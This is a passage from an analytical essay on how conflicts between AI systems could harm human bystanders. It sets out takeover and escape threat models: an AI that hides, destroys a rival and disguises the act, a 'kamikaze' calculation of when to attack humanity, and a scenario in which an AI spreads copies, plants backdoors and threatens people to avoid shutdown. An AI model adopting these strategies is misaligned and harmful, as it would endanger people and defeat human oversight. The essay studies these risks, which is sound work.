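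Biological attack is offence dominant if releasing a harmful organism is easier than detecting it, treating the sick and stopping the spread. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have this advantage, because the organism multiplies by itself while a cure takes time to develop. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates the present balance as strongly favouring offence, though it calls its ratings speculative. Nearly everyone who fell ill in such an attack would be a bystander. Because disease doesn't damage computers, an AI system would gain an advantage over its rival this way only if the rival depended on people to run its hardware, or cared about them enough to give in to a threat.

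The difficulty of a physical attack depends on what the attacker wants. Herd argues that it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one, and cheap drones can damage very expensive buildings. Occupying and holding a place is much harder, as the three-to-one rule suggests. An AI system that only wants to deprive its rival of a data centre can do so by damaging or destroying it, but one that wants the data centre for itself has to capture and hold it, and so has a reason to leave the building standing.

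### Why attackers would strike things that people need

Premise 2 has the most evidence. In the war that began in 2026 between Iran and the United States, both countries struck data centres. *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (The National, 2026) reported that in March drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The attacks interrupted power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on these facilities. Several large Emirati banks had trouble with their apps and phone services at the same time, although it was unclear whether the strikes were the cause.

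Some of the harm was permanent. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that about six months later Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers who also kept copies elsewhere could recover, so the damage depended partly on precautions they had taken before the war.

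These attacks by states show how a shared building becomes a target, though not what AI systems would choose to do. According to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN news story published by Egypt Independent, Iran justified a second strike in Bahrain in July by saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy quoted in the story, says that one data centre can hold military data and serve ordinary businesses at the same time. An AI system attacking a rival in a shared data centre may not be able to tell which racks are running the rival and which hold a hospital's records, or may not bother to find out.

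Premise 3 also requires that hitting shared infrastructure helps the attacker. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI system that guards a house. Another system can defeat it without entering the house by cutting off the electricity. To be safe, the guard would have to monitor and control much more of the world than the house. Two systems that reasoned this way would compete for the local power station, even if neither had a quarrel with the other people who use it.

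An AI system might damage a power grid it depends on if its rival would lose more. This limits an objection to premise 3, which is that a system would protect the grid and the factories because it needs electricity and chips too. The objection is strong when both sides would lose equally, but often they wouldn't. Suppose two systems each run 100 racks of processors on the same grid, but A has generators for 80 racks and B for only 30. If A cuts the grid, it loses 20 racks and B loses 70, which leaves A with more than twice as much hardware as B. A would leave the grid alone if it cared only about its total resources, but it might give up the 20 racks if it expected a fight to the death. Even a system that protects the infrastructure it needs may not protect what people need. A might preserve a chip factory and let the power lines to a nearby town fail.

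A weak system may have even less to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers one that expects its developers to shut it down or delete it. The system might attack power, finance and communications at once, then gather resources during the chaos. The opponents in the essay are humans, but a system that expected a rival AI to destroy it would have the same motive.

A large fight between AI systems could hurt people even if it stayed digital, because people keep their money and medical records on computers. NotPetya, a hostile program released in 2017, disrupted shipping and factories. Digital attacks can also break machinery, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the transformers in a power grid can take years to replace. A dispute between agents on a single server may well stay digital, since they could steal each other's passwords and delete each other's files without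 having a reason to strike physical infrastructure.

A fight may escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how states might step up attacks on a rival's AI project, starting with spying and secret sabotage of its training, then moving on to open cyber attacks on its data centres or the power plants that supply them. If those failed, the states might use physical strikes, and after that they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because cyber attacks should be enough. But the earlier steps may not work between evenly matched systems with good defences.

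### Could fear of retaliation protect bystanders?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual vulnerability can prevent conflict. Because each state could disable the other's most advanced AI project, each would hold back from seeking complete dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Applied to two AI systems, the argument contradicts premise 3, because A has no reason to attack B's power supply if doing so would bring an equal attack on its own.

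*Towards mutually assured cooperation* replies that it is hard to detect when one side gains a decisive lead, so its rivals may strike early, and some might even consider nuclear weapons. Herd adds that nuclear deterrence has so far had to work with only nine participants. He thinks a handful of governments with very advanced AI systems could survive in a similar standoff, but not indefinitely.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that maintaining the standoff requires each side to know how the other would respond to an attack, and requires states to keep large numbers of AI chips away from extremists who might not fear retaliation. If deterrence fails and states carry out their threats against data centres and power plants, the attacks would hurt bystanders whom deterrence was meant to protect.

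Premise 4, like any agreed limit on the fighting, depends on whether either side needs people or cares about them. A system that needs workers in power stations and chip factories may stop needing them once robots can do the work. Herd's attacker treats keeping the Earth and humanity intact as a bonus, which it will give up if it has to. Any reason to spare people is weaker when a system thinks it is about to lose.

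Attackers may also want outsiders to suffer. The CNN story describes Iran's strategy as countering military strength with economic pain, and lists refineries and tourist attractions among the targets in neighbouring countries. An AI system could likewise threaten or harm bystanders to put pressure on a rival, but this would work only if the rival or its owners cared about them.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build large AI data centres in remote places, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, to reduce the harm if deterrence fails. They also want inspections that distinguish dangerous AI projects from data centres that only run everyday services, so that attackers have less reason to hit both. Remote sites would keep explosions away from homes, but a hospital that stored its only patient records in a data centre would still lose them if the centre were destroyed.

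## Would a much stronger system win quickly and with little damage?

If one AI system is far stronger than its rival, it may win before much fighting takes place. The loser would have no time to cut a region's electricity or threaten a city, and the winner would not need to. People outside the conflict might notice only that some online service had stopped working. This idea owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future.

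### How large a lead is decisive?

Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on his book, gives his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project that used its advantage to take control would become a singleton, his term for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. He thinks a superintelligent system with this advantage would be more likely than a group of humans to use it to take control.

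Whether a lead is decisive depends heavily on how fast AI systems improve. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If a system's ability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes it about 19% more capable than its rival. If ability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 90 times as capable. A rival that started only slightly later could therefore be far behind when the leader becomes superintelligent.

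Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for the same post, replies that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. One reader objects that a project could dominate the world with a smaller advantage, for example by outmatching all the armies of the northern hemisphere or by stealing what others produce. Christiano answers that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a rich AI firm's assets than to lose their own to it.

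A system needs a much smaller lead to beat one rival than to beat the world, as long as the rival's owners and allies stay out of the fight. But a slight lead may not be enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that systems just below superintelligence might be able to resist a superintelligent one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), question whether any level of ability would let a system dominate everything one level below it. They add that today's security cannot stop a state from stealing a leading model, and that such a theft would let a skilled competitor catch up.

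Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that gradual progress could also produce a decisive lead, but he later added a note saying the argument contained a big mistake. The wider question remains open. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, while others expect countermeasures or spying to wipe out its lead.

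A decisive advantage is also weak evidence of how much damage the winner will do. One of Grace's readers gave the Spanish conquest of the Americas as an example of such an advantage, since a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish had many local allies and carried diseases to which the defenders had no immunity. The conquest was very unequal and still did great damage.

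### The Silent War

*The Silent War*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name A. Nobody, predicts an entirely one-sided conflict between superintelligent systems. The first sign would be the sudden, unexplained failure of an advanced AI system. Researchers would look for a cause, find none and start over.

In A. Nobody's account, the attacker hides while it maps its rival's processors, network connections and backups, and it strikes only once it can reach all of them. The attack might take seconds. To reach backups with no network connection, the attacker would use hacked industrial robots, drones, or people it had paid or tricked into helping. Afterwards it would disguise the rival's failure as an ordinary fault, and it might corrupt research data to make the rival's design look hopeless.

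A. Nobody argues that killing an AI system should be easier than killing humanity. To wipe out humans, an attacker would have to search every continent for survivors, whereas a single attack on the right weak points might destroy a rival AI system. This is a sensible reason to expect less spillover from a fight between AI systems than from a war on people. But A. Nobody also expects the winner to turn on humans next, because humans could build another rival.

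The essay is speculation, as its author, A. Nobody, says. A. Nobody suggests looking for advanced AI projects that fail irreversibly for no apparent reason. But if the attacker can disguise its work perfectly, the theory also fits failures with ordinary explanations and long periods in which nobody notices anything, so better evidence may not fix this problem with the argument.

The attacker's plan to wait until it is certain of success is also in tension with A. Nobody's claim that when two systems are about equally advanced, whichever detects the other first has an overwhelming advantage. An attacker that expects a rival to be searching for it risks being detected first if it waits for certainty. Waiting makes more sense for a system that is far ahead and knows it.

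### What a clean win requires

To win quickly and with little spillover, the attacker has to find every copy and backup of its rival, reach them all before any can respond, and stay undetected until it has finished. Stuxnet is the usual real-world example of such an attack, but the machines it targeted couldn't copy themselves.

#### Finding every copy

An attacker has to know how many copies a rival keeps, and the more there are, the higher its chance of destroying each one must be. If the attempts are independent, a 90% chance of destroying all of 20 copies requires a 99.5% chance against each. With 100 copies, it requires 99.9%.

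Nobody suggests that the attacker could predict where its rival would hide backups, and Fearon gives a reason to doubt that it could in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If a general chooses where to attack by privately tossing a coin, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice, because it lacks the necessary information about the toss. A system could choose its hiding places in the same way.

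Fearon mainly asks whether a superintelligent system could destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in one strike. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried stores, and then thousands of steps would have to go right at once. The defender could add decoys, or hide weapons in the oceans or inside the attacker's own country. Nobody could rehearse the full attack, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could work out the chances of success. He concludes that such a system is unlikely to be highly confident that the strike would work.

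An AI system is easier to hide than a submarine, since a copy can sit on a disk in a drawer. But the copy is harmless there. It needs hardware to run on before it can fight, and a large data centre is difficult to conceal. An attacker with a stolen copy of its rival could practise breaking into it, though that wouldn't reveal where the backups are. So the attacker may be able to stop its rival from doing much, even if it can't erase every copy. A. Nobody falls back on this position and concedes that some copies may survive, dormant or in fragments. The winner would then watch for them and suppress them while it grew stronger.

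That would still be a victory, but a slow one, and the winner would have to monitor a great many computers that belong to other people. It might also decide to attack everything that could contain a copy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) gives an idea of the harm this could cause. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do about a hostile AI system that had spread around the world.

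One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary building materials might protect many computers, but the damage to power grids could be enormous. Other countries might also mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.

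Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services everywhere, and it probably wouldn't work completely because the network has so many alternative routes. Vermeer also considers using a specialised AI program to hunt the hostile one. This could be more precise, but it is speculative, and the program might escape control. He finds none of the three options reliable. A superintelligent attacker might have better tools than the United States does now, but it would still have to choose between missing some copies and damaging many machines that contain none.

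#### Reaching them together

An attack that arrives in stages gives the remaining copies time to move or retaliate, which is a serious obstacle when the rival's hardware is spread across a large country. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A cyber attack could reach many places at once, but Fearon expects it to disable a command system only temporarily. The attacker would have to follow up with physical force or overthrow the government that owns the system.

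Greater intelligence doesn't immediately give a system the means to win quickly and with little damage. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions before anyone can use the swarm. The rival may notice the preparations during that time. A stronger system with no robots or drones of its own might have to rely on human helpers to reach disconnected backups, and each additional helper could make a mistake or reveal the plan.

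If a nuclear-armed state owns or protects the weaker system, disabling the system may not end the conflict. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. A system could therefore be thousands of times better at hacking than its rival and still be unable to attack it safely. Fearon thinks states would still be able to threaten nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

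#### Acting unseen

Searching for copies takes time, and each day of searching gives the rival or its owners another chance to notice. If an intruder has a 5% chance of being caught each week, it has only a 36% chance of remaining undetected after 20 weeks. The attacker therefore has to decide whether finding more copies is worth the greater risk of being detected before it strikes.

A. Nobody lists several signs that might reveal a hidden war, including unexplained surges in computing or electricity use, infrastructure failures and strange faults in public services. Some of these would themselves harm bystanders. The essay treats them mostly as clues that the attacker would try to cover up, but a power failure at a hospital would harm patients whether or not anyone discovered its cause.

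People may also notice an attack and blame the wrong party. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyber attack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If a country's leading AI system failed without explanation during a crisis, the government might suspect an enemy state and retaliate. An attacker that hid its role well could make this more likely.

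Secrecy can also prevent a peaceful settlement. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation it would have avoided had it known its systems were compromised.

### Pivotal acts

Some writers imagine a powerful system using its lead before it has serious rivals. In this context, a pivotal act is a single act by one system that stops anyone from building competitors. The usual example is a swarm of microscopic robots that melts the world's GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI systems. This need not kill anybody, and it would prevent later fights between AI systems by destroying the hardware those systems need. But GPUs also do other work, so their owners would suffer some of the harm.

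In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd doubts that an early system could manage anything like this. He expects AI to improve slowly enough that the first system with a lead would have to use more conventional methods. It might break into existing projects to sabotage them, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. Herd calls such an attempt "risky or bloody". It could fail or lead to nuclear war.

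The people in charge might not dare to attempt a pivotal act. Herd thinks a government would be more willing than a company, but its attempt would also be more likely to escalate. He originally expected nobody to attempt one early on. After discussing the essay with readers, he predicted that the first groups to control such systems would probably try despite the danger, because letting rivals multiply looked even worse.

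An early attempt at a pivotal act faces fewer rivals but has weaker tools. Waiting brings better tools, though rivals may have them by then too. If others expect a pivotal act, they have a reason to attack first, just as a declining state may prefer war now to worse terms later. Herd hopes the leading groups will declare a worldwide halt to further development, share the benefits widely and use their AI systems to enforce the halt with as little force as possible.

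*My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947, before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. It suggests that superintelligence might give its owner a similar advantage and perhaps allow a "bloodless regime change" instead of a bombing. But it is unclear whether even the nuclear attack would have brought a quick victory. One of Grace's readers points out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. It might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

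### Two models of an unequal fight

We can't use formal models to determine whether a quick win with little damage is possible, but we can use them to separate the winner's losses from the damage the fight causes.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a model of combat in 1916 that fits a battle between two visible drone fleets. Every drone can fire at every enemy drone, so each side loses drones at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still flying. If the drones are equally good, Lanchester's square law says that the difference between the squares of the two fleets' sizes stays constant throughout the battle.

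Suppose A has 200 drones and B has 100. The difference between the squares of these numbers is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. When B has none left, A has √30,000, or about 173. It has lost about 27 drones, or 13% of its fleet. The table adds two cases and assumes that each drone destroys one enemy per hour.

| Drones at the start (A against B) | A's losses | Drones destroyed on both sides | Length of the fight |
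|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 100 | 100 (100%) | 200 | No definite end |
| 200 against 100 | 27 (13%) | 127 | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 against 100 | 5 (0.5%) | 105 | 6 minutes |

With a tenfold advantage, A wins quickly and loses only 5 drones. Bystanders benefit less, because B loses all 100 of its drones however strong A is, so the total destroyed falls only from 200 to 105. If stray fire and falling wreckage increase in proportion to the number of drones destroyed, even a huge gap only roughly halves the harm. The gap would reduce the harm further if B surrendered on seeing A's fleet.

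In this model, greater numbers help more than better equipment because each extra drone adds firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. With 100 drones on each side, A's drones would have to be four times as effective as B's for A to lose only 13% of its drones.

The model leaves out retreat, reinforcements and hiding. A side that can't see its targets gains much less from superior numbers, so the square law doesn't describe a search for hidden backups. The model also has a mixed record in real battles. Engel (1954) found that it matched American losses at Iwo Jima well, but Lucas and Turkes (2004) found that no simple version of Lanchester's equations fitted the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes very well.

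The drones in Lanchester's model also fight as hard as they can regardless of what is at stake. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side chooses how much effort to make. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, such as control of a data centre. Effort might mean attempts to break into the other's machines, and each attempt uses computing time. If A makes x units of effort and B makes y, A wins with probability x/(x + y).

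Each side keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. This happens when 100y/(x + y)² = cA for A and 100x/(x + y)² = cB for B, where cA and cB are their costs per unit of effort. Adding the two equations gives 100/(x + y) = cA + cB, so total effort equals 100 divided by the sum of the two unit costs.

| | A's unit cost | B's unit cost | A's effort | B's effort | Total effort | Total spending |
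|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| B becomes weaker | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| A becomes stronger | 1/9 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 90 | 18 |

In both unequal cases, A is nine times as efficient as B and wins 90% of the time. But total effort falls from 50 to 10 if the gap comes from B becoming weaker, and rises to 90 if it comes from A becoming stronger. When B becomes weaker, it has little chance of winning and hardly resists, so A doesn't need to do much either. When A becomes more efficient, B also resists less, but each attack takes so few of A's resources that A makes far more of them.

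If damage to bystanders rises with effort, a gap protects them when it comes from a weaker laggard but may put them in greater danger when it comes from a stronger leader. Bystanders could still gain in the second case if A's better technology makes its attacks more precise. A's 81 units of effort and B's 9 do less damage than the original 50 only if each of A's units does less than about half as much harm as before. If harm rises with total spending instead, for example because the fight takes electricity and processors away from other users, both gaps reduce it from 50 to 18.

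The numbers depend on strong assumptions. Both sides choose once, at the same time, and know each other's costs. The prize stays the same however much they fight, and extra effort always improves the odds as the formula describes. The order of moves doesn't matter much. If A moves first and B can see what it has done, A makes just enough effort for B to give up, which still takes far less when B is weak (about 11 units) than when A is very efficient (100 units).

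The contest also assumes that the two sides fight. A strong leader might instead win the prize by making a credible threat, without causing this kind of damage.

### Evidence from wars and animal contests

Human wars are a rough test of whether unequal rivals fight less often and for less time. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) examined more than 200,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. He measured each state's power by combining its military, industrial and population resources. He found that wars were less likely to begin when one state was overwhelmingly stronger.

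Bremer ranked the difference in power fifth of six predictors, behind a shared border, the lack of an alliance, the level of economic development and the lack of democracy. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) links the danger of equal power to uncertainty, because closely matched rivals find it harder to agree on who would win. This explanation fits the bargaining model, in which private information can prevent a deal.

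Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, studied the wars that did begin using hazard analysis, which estimates how different conditions affect a war's chance of ending at any given time. Wars between evenly matched sides tended to last longer. Terrain and military strategy also made a large difference, so a weaker side could prolong a war by avoiding a decisive battle. Slantchev (2004), using data on 104 interstate wars in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, also found that wars between states of similar strength lasted longer.

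These studies all have to measure power before it is tested in battle. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio of resources political scientists usually use predicts the winners of military disputes barely better than guesswork. They used machine learning to build a much better measure from the same data. The weakness of the standard measure makes it harder to tell how much a true power gap shortens wars. Comparing two AI systems by their number of processors could be misleading for the same reason.

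A weak state that expects to lose quickly will also often give in without fighting, so the unequal wars in the record are disproportionately those in which the weaker side thought it could hold out. The record may therefore overstate how long a typical unequal conflict would last if the weaker side couldn't back down. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of conflicts between very unequal opponents over about two centuries, including more than half of those since 1950.

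Biologists can measure fighting ability more directly, by weighing the contestants. Enquist and colleagues (1990) staged fights between male cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, with varying differences in weight. The closer the two were in weight, the longer they tended to fight. This supported the theory of sequential assessment, in which each animal learns how it compares with its rival as the fight continues, and the weaker one leaves once it is confident that it would lose, which takes less time when the difference is large.

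In *The Mismeasure of Animal Contests*, Taylor and Elwood (2003) showed that the same pattern can appear even if the animals learn nothing about each other. If each animal keeps going until it reaches its own limit, the weaker one leaves first, so its stamina determines how long the contest lasts. Very unequal pairs tend to include an especially weak animal, so their contests are short on average. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at the winner's and the loser's size separately. Later studies have found support for different explanations in different species.

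The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the stronger side becomes stronger still. If the weaker side compares itself with its rival, it should give up sooner. If it fights until it reaches its own limit, a stronger opponent makes no difference unless it can bring that limit closer by injuring or exhausting the weaker side. An AI system that expects its opponent to delete it has little reason to give up, so the length of the fight would depend on how quickly the opponent could find the system's last working copy.

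## When could a large power gap make bystanders less safe?

A large power gap could be worse for bystanders than a small one for any of three reasons. A system that expects to lose can act desperately before it is disabled, other systems may join forces against the strongest, and a winner with no rivals left can treat people as it likes. However, a strong system may also disable a weak one before much fighting takes place.

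### Gambling on long odds

The kamikaze scenario is a simple model of an AI system that wants complete control of the world. The system must defeat humanity and then every other AI system with the same goal. Its chance of ending up in control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the effective number of systems competing for control, including itself. Strong competitors add more to this number than weak ones. For example, a system with a 40% chance of defeating humanity and three equally strong competitors has a 10% chance of ending up in control.

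Waiting improves an AI system's chance of defeating humans, because it can gather knowledge and resources. But new competitors keep appearing, so the best time to attack depends on whether that chance grows faster than the number of competitors. Suppose two systems each start with a 1% chance of defeating humans and no competitors. The fast improver's chance doubles every year, while the number of competing systems grows by half. The slow improver's chance grows by half every year, while the number of competing systems doubles.

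| Years of waiting | Fast improver's chance of final success | Slow improver's chance of final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% ÷ 2.25 = 1.8% | 2.25% ÷ 4 = 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% ÷ 5.1 = 3.2% | 5.1% ÷ 16 = 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% ÷ 11.4 = 5.6% | 11.4% ÷ 64 = 0.18% |
| 8 | 100% ÷ 25.6 = 3.9% | 25.6% ÷ 256 = 0.10% |

The fast improver should wait between six and seven years, until it is sure of defeating humanity, and then attack at once, because further delay only adds competitors. The slow improver should attack immediately, even with only a 1% chance of success, because its chances will never be better. The same is true for any starting chance, even 0.001%.

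The same reasoning applies to a weak system whose only enemy is a stronger AI system that improves faster. If many systems were in this position, people could face repeated attacks that mostly failed but still killed some people. If a hundred independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The first failures would probably lead people to tighten security, which would lower the odds for later attackers.

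An AI system that improves slowly might instead try to delay its competitors by making people afraid of AI. Suppose that after three years it tricks another system into an attack that kills a few hundred or a few thousand bystanders. Governments respond by restricting new AI systems, so the number of competitors grows by a fifth each year instead of doubling. Even if the restrictions halve the plotter's own chance of defeating humans, its chance of final success reaches about 2% after 13 years, twice its chance from an immediate attack. If the plot takes six years to arrange, there are too many competitors by then, and the plotter would have done better to attack on the first day.

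The model's result depends on how quickly the number of competitors grows. If only a few organisations can afford to build such a system, waiting is the better strategy even for a system that improves slowly. A system weak enough to be desperate may also be too weak to do much damage. Bystanders are in most danger from a system that has little chance of winning but can still kill a great many people.

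A more basic problem is that the kamikaze model leaves out the option of a deal. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect to fall behind as the United States uses its larger stock of computing hardware to improve Elara-3. Under the model, they would attack immediately. They bargain instead, because a guaranteed share of the universe is worth more to them than a one-in-ten chance of all of it. But much of their bargaining power comes from their ability to kill people if the talks fail.

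### Hostages and cover

The bargaining model can show how much a weaker side gains by threatening bystanders. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war over a stake worth 100, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. A will accept no settlement worth less than 85. B then threatens to release a deadly virus if war breaks out, and A cares enough about people to count their deaths as a further loss of 60. A will now accept as little as 25. The threat would gain B nothing if A were indifferent to people.

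Because Elara-3 cares about people, threatening them is also an effective way to pressure it. It settles for a quarter of outer space, partly to avoid mass death and partly because it prefers a guaranteed small share to the risk of losing everything.

Agent-4 also protects itself by spreading to other countries. It leaks copies of itself onto public websites, then tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin to use it. It secretly helps criminal gangs, which makes governments more eager for its help in fighting crime, and it hides backdoors in their military software. The United States can then no longer attack Agent-4 without also attacking other countries' computers, including some that control weapons.

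A successful threat need not kill anyone. B loses its leverage once it releases the virus, so it has a reason to hold back while a deal is possible. In the AI Futures Project story, the biological weapons stay in storage, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 start bargaining only after they have tried to start a world war. When the United States responds with restraint to Iran's drone strike, the two systems conclude that they probably can't escalate the conflict enough to cripple humanity's defences. A more aggressive American response might have led to that war.

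Private information makes hostage-taking more dangerous. If A doubts that B has a working virus, B may want to prove it by releasing some of it. B may also overestimate how much A cares about the victims and demand more than A will concede.

### How weak and strong sides treat civilians

Evidence from civil wars gives some support to the idea that weakness leads to violence against outsiders. Wood (2010), in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians*, analysed records of deliberate killings of civilians from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and found that comparatively strong rebel groups killed fewer civilians than weaker ones. He argues that rebels need civilian support, and that weak groups rely more on force to get it because they have little protection or other benefits to offer in return.

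Weak rebels also sharply increased their violence against civilians when government forces killed indiscriminately, while strong rebels used comparatively less. Wood argues that people who fear the government need less persuasion to join the rebels, but only if the rebels can protect them. Violence may also be partly a cause of weakness, since a group that kills the people it depends on may stay weak.

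Wood (2014), in *Opportunities to kill or incentives for restraint?*, argues that a weak group may have more reason to kill civilians, but a strong one has more soldiers and weapons to do it with. Using data on conflicts from 1989 to 2009, he found that the effect of military strength depended on where a group got its resources. Stronger groups were less violent toward civilians if they relied on local people, but more violent if they relied on foreign sponsors or illegal trade.

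The Rally for Congolese Democracy, for example, was relatively well armed but got its support from Rwanda and Uganda and from selling looted resources. It never won over the local population, and it attacked civilians on a large scale. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front started out much weaker than the Ethiopian government but built local support by providing security, health care and schools. Its relations with civilians were more peaceful.

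An AI system needs electricity, computers and perhaps some human helpers, but it doesn't depend on local people for food or recruits. Wood's first finding may therefore have little bearing on weak AI systems. Because they don't depend on local people, AI systems seem more like the foreign-funded groups, among which the strong were more dangerous than the weak. Even this comparison is loose, because such groups tend to attract violent opportunists whom their commanders struggle to control, while copies of a single AI system might be much more disciplined.

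The stronger side in a war also kills civilians. According to the Uppsala data, governments deliberately killed about 977,000 civilians in civil conflicts up to 2022, while rebels killed about 529,000. Governments are usually the stronger side, so even if weak rebels are more violent than strong rebels, the weaker side in a war doesn't necessarily do most of the killing.

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 to find out why some involved the intentional killing of very large numbers of civilians. It found strong statistical evidence that governments often used such killing as a calculated strategy against major guerrilla movements. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on civilians for supplies, so a government may attack the civilians instead.

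This finding applies to AI systems better than Wood's does, because an AI system in hiding would also depend on outsiders, though for computers and electricity rather than food. A much stronger rival that couldn't find the hidden copies would have a similar reason to attack the computers and power supplies that kept them running. Unlike a government fighting guerrillas, it wouldn't need to kill the machines' owners, but many people might die if hospitals and water pumps stopped working.

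Downes points out in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* that governments have sometimes defeated insurgents through indiscriminate violence, even though it can drive civilians to join the rebels. His case study is the Boer War of 1899–1902, in which the British burned farms and moved families into camps where tens of thousands died. An AI system might have even less reason to fear a backlash, because a computer it has wiped can't join the other side. The computer's owner could, but that would matter only if the owner had something useful to contribute.

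*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), an earlier article by the same author, traces attacks on civilians in wars between states to two main causes. In a long, costly war, a state may become desperate to win and to save its own soldiers' lives. A state may also want to annex land and see the inhabitants as an obstacle. A large power gap should reduce the first danger if it leads to a quick victory, but it does not reduce the second. An AI system that wanted land for factories or solar panels might also see the people living there as an obstacle.

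### When everyone turns on the leader

A system can be stronger than any one of its rivals and still weaker than all of them together. Suppose the leader has 40 drones and each of five rivals has 12. Under Lanchester's square law, the leader can defeat the rivals one at a time and have about 30 drones left. If the rivals combine their 60 drones, they destroy the leader's entire fleet and have about 45 left.

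If the leading AI system is close to building a weapon that could wipe out humanity and every other AI system at once, its rivals have a strong reason to unite against it. This scenario is called "crabs in a bucket", after the idea that crabs pull down any crab that is about to climb out. Stopping the leader becomes the most urgent goal of every other system, and they may even help humans do it. Once the leader has been stopped, the next strongest system becomes the target.

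A small power gap might benefit people because no system would get far enough ahead to take over. People could also play the systems off against one another, since an attack on one would usually benefit the rest. The systems would unite against people only to stop something that threatened all of them, such as a plan to shut off the electricity grid. Although humanity lived without electricity for most of its history, shutting off the grid would be a last resort for people too, because some now depend on it to survive, such as patients on ventilators.

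Each round could still be a war that harms bystanders. A leader that expects its rivals to unite has a reason to hide its strength or attack them one by one before they do, as the drone example suggests. An alliance against the leader may also endanger people. In the AI Futures Project scenario, countries that fear American dominance use Agent-4 to launch cyber attacks on American AI projects, and Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons. The leading system there, Elara-3, is the one that cares about people.

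An alliance against the leader might never form. Every rival would prefer to let the others do the fighting, and the leader could offer one of them a share of the winnings to stay out. It is also unclear whether weaker systems would side with humans or with other AI systems. Humans can offer property and legal rights backed by existing courts, while a system planning to break the law gives its partners little reason to trust its promises.

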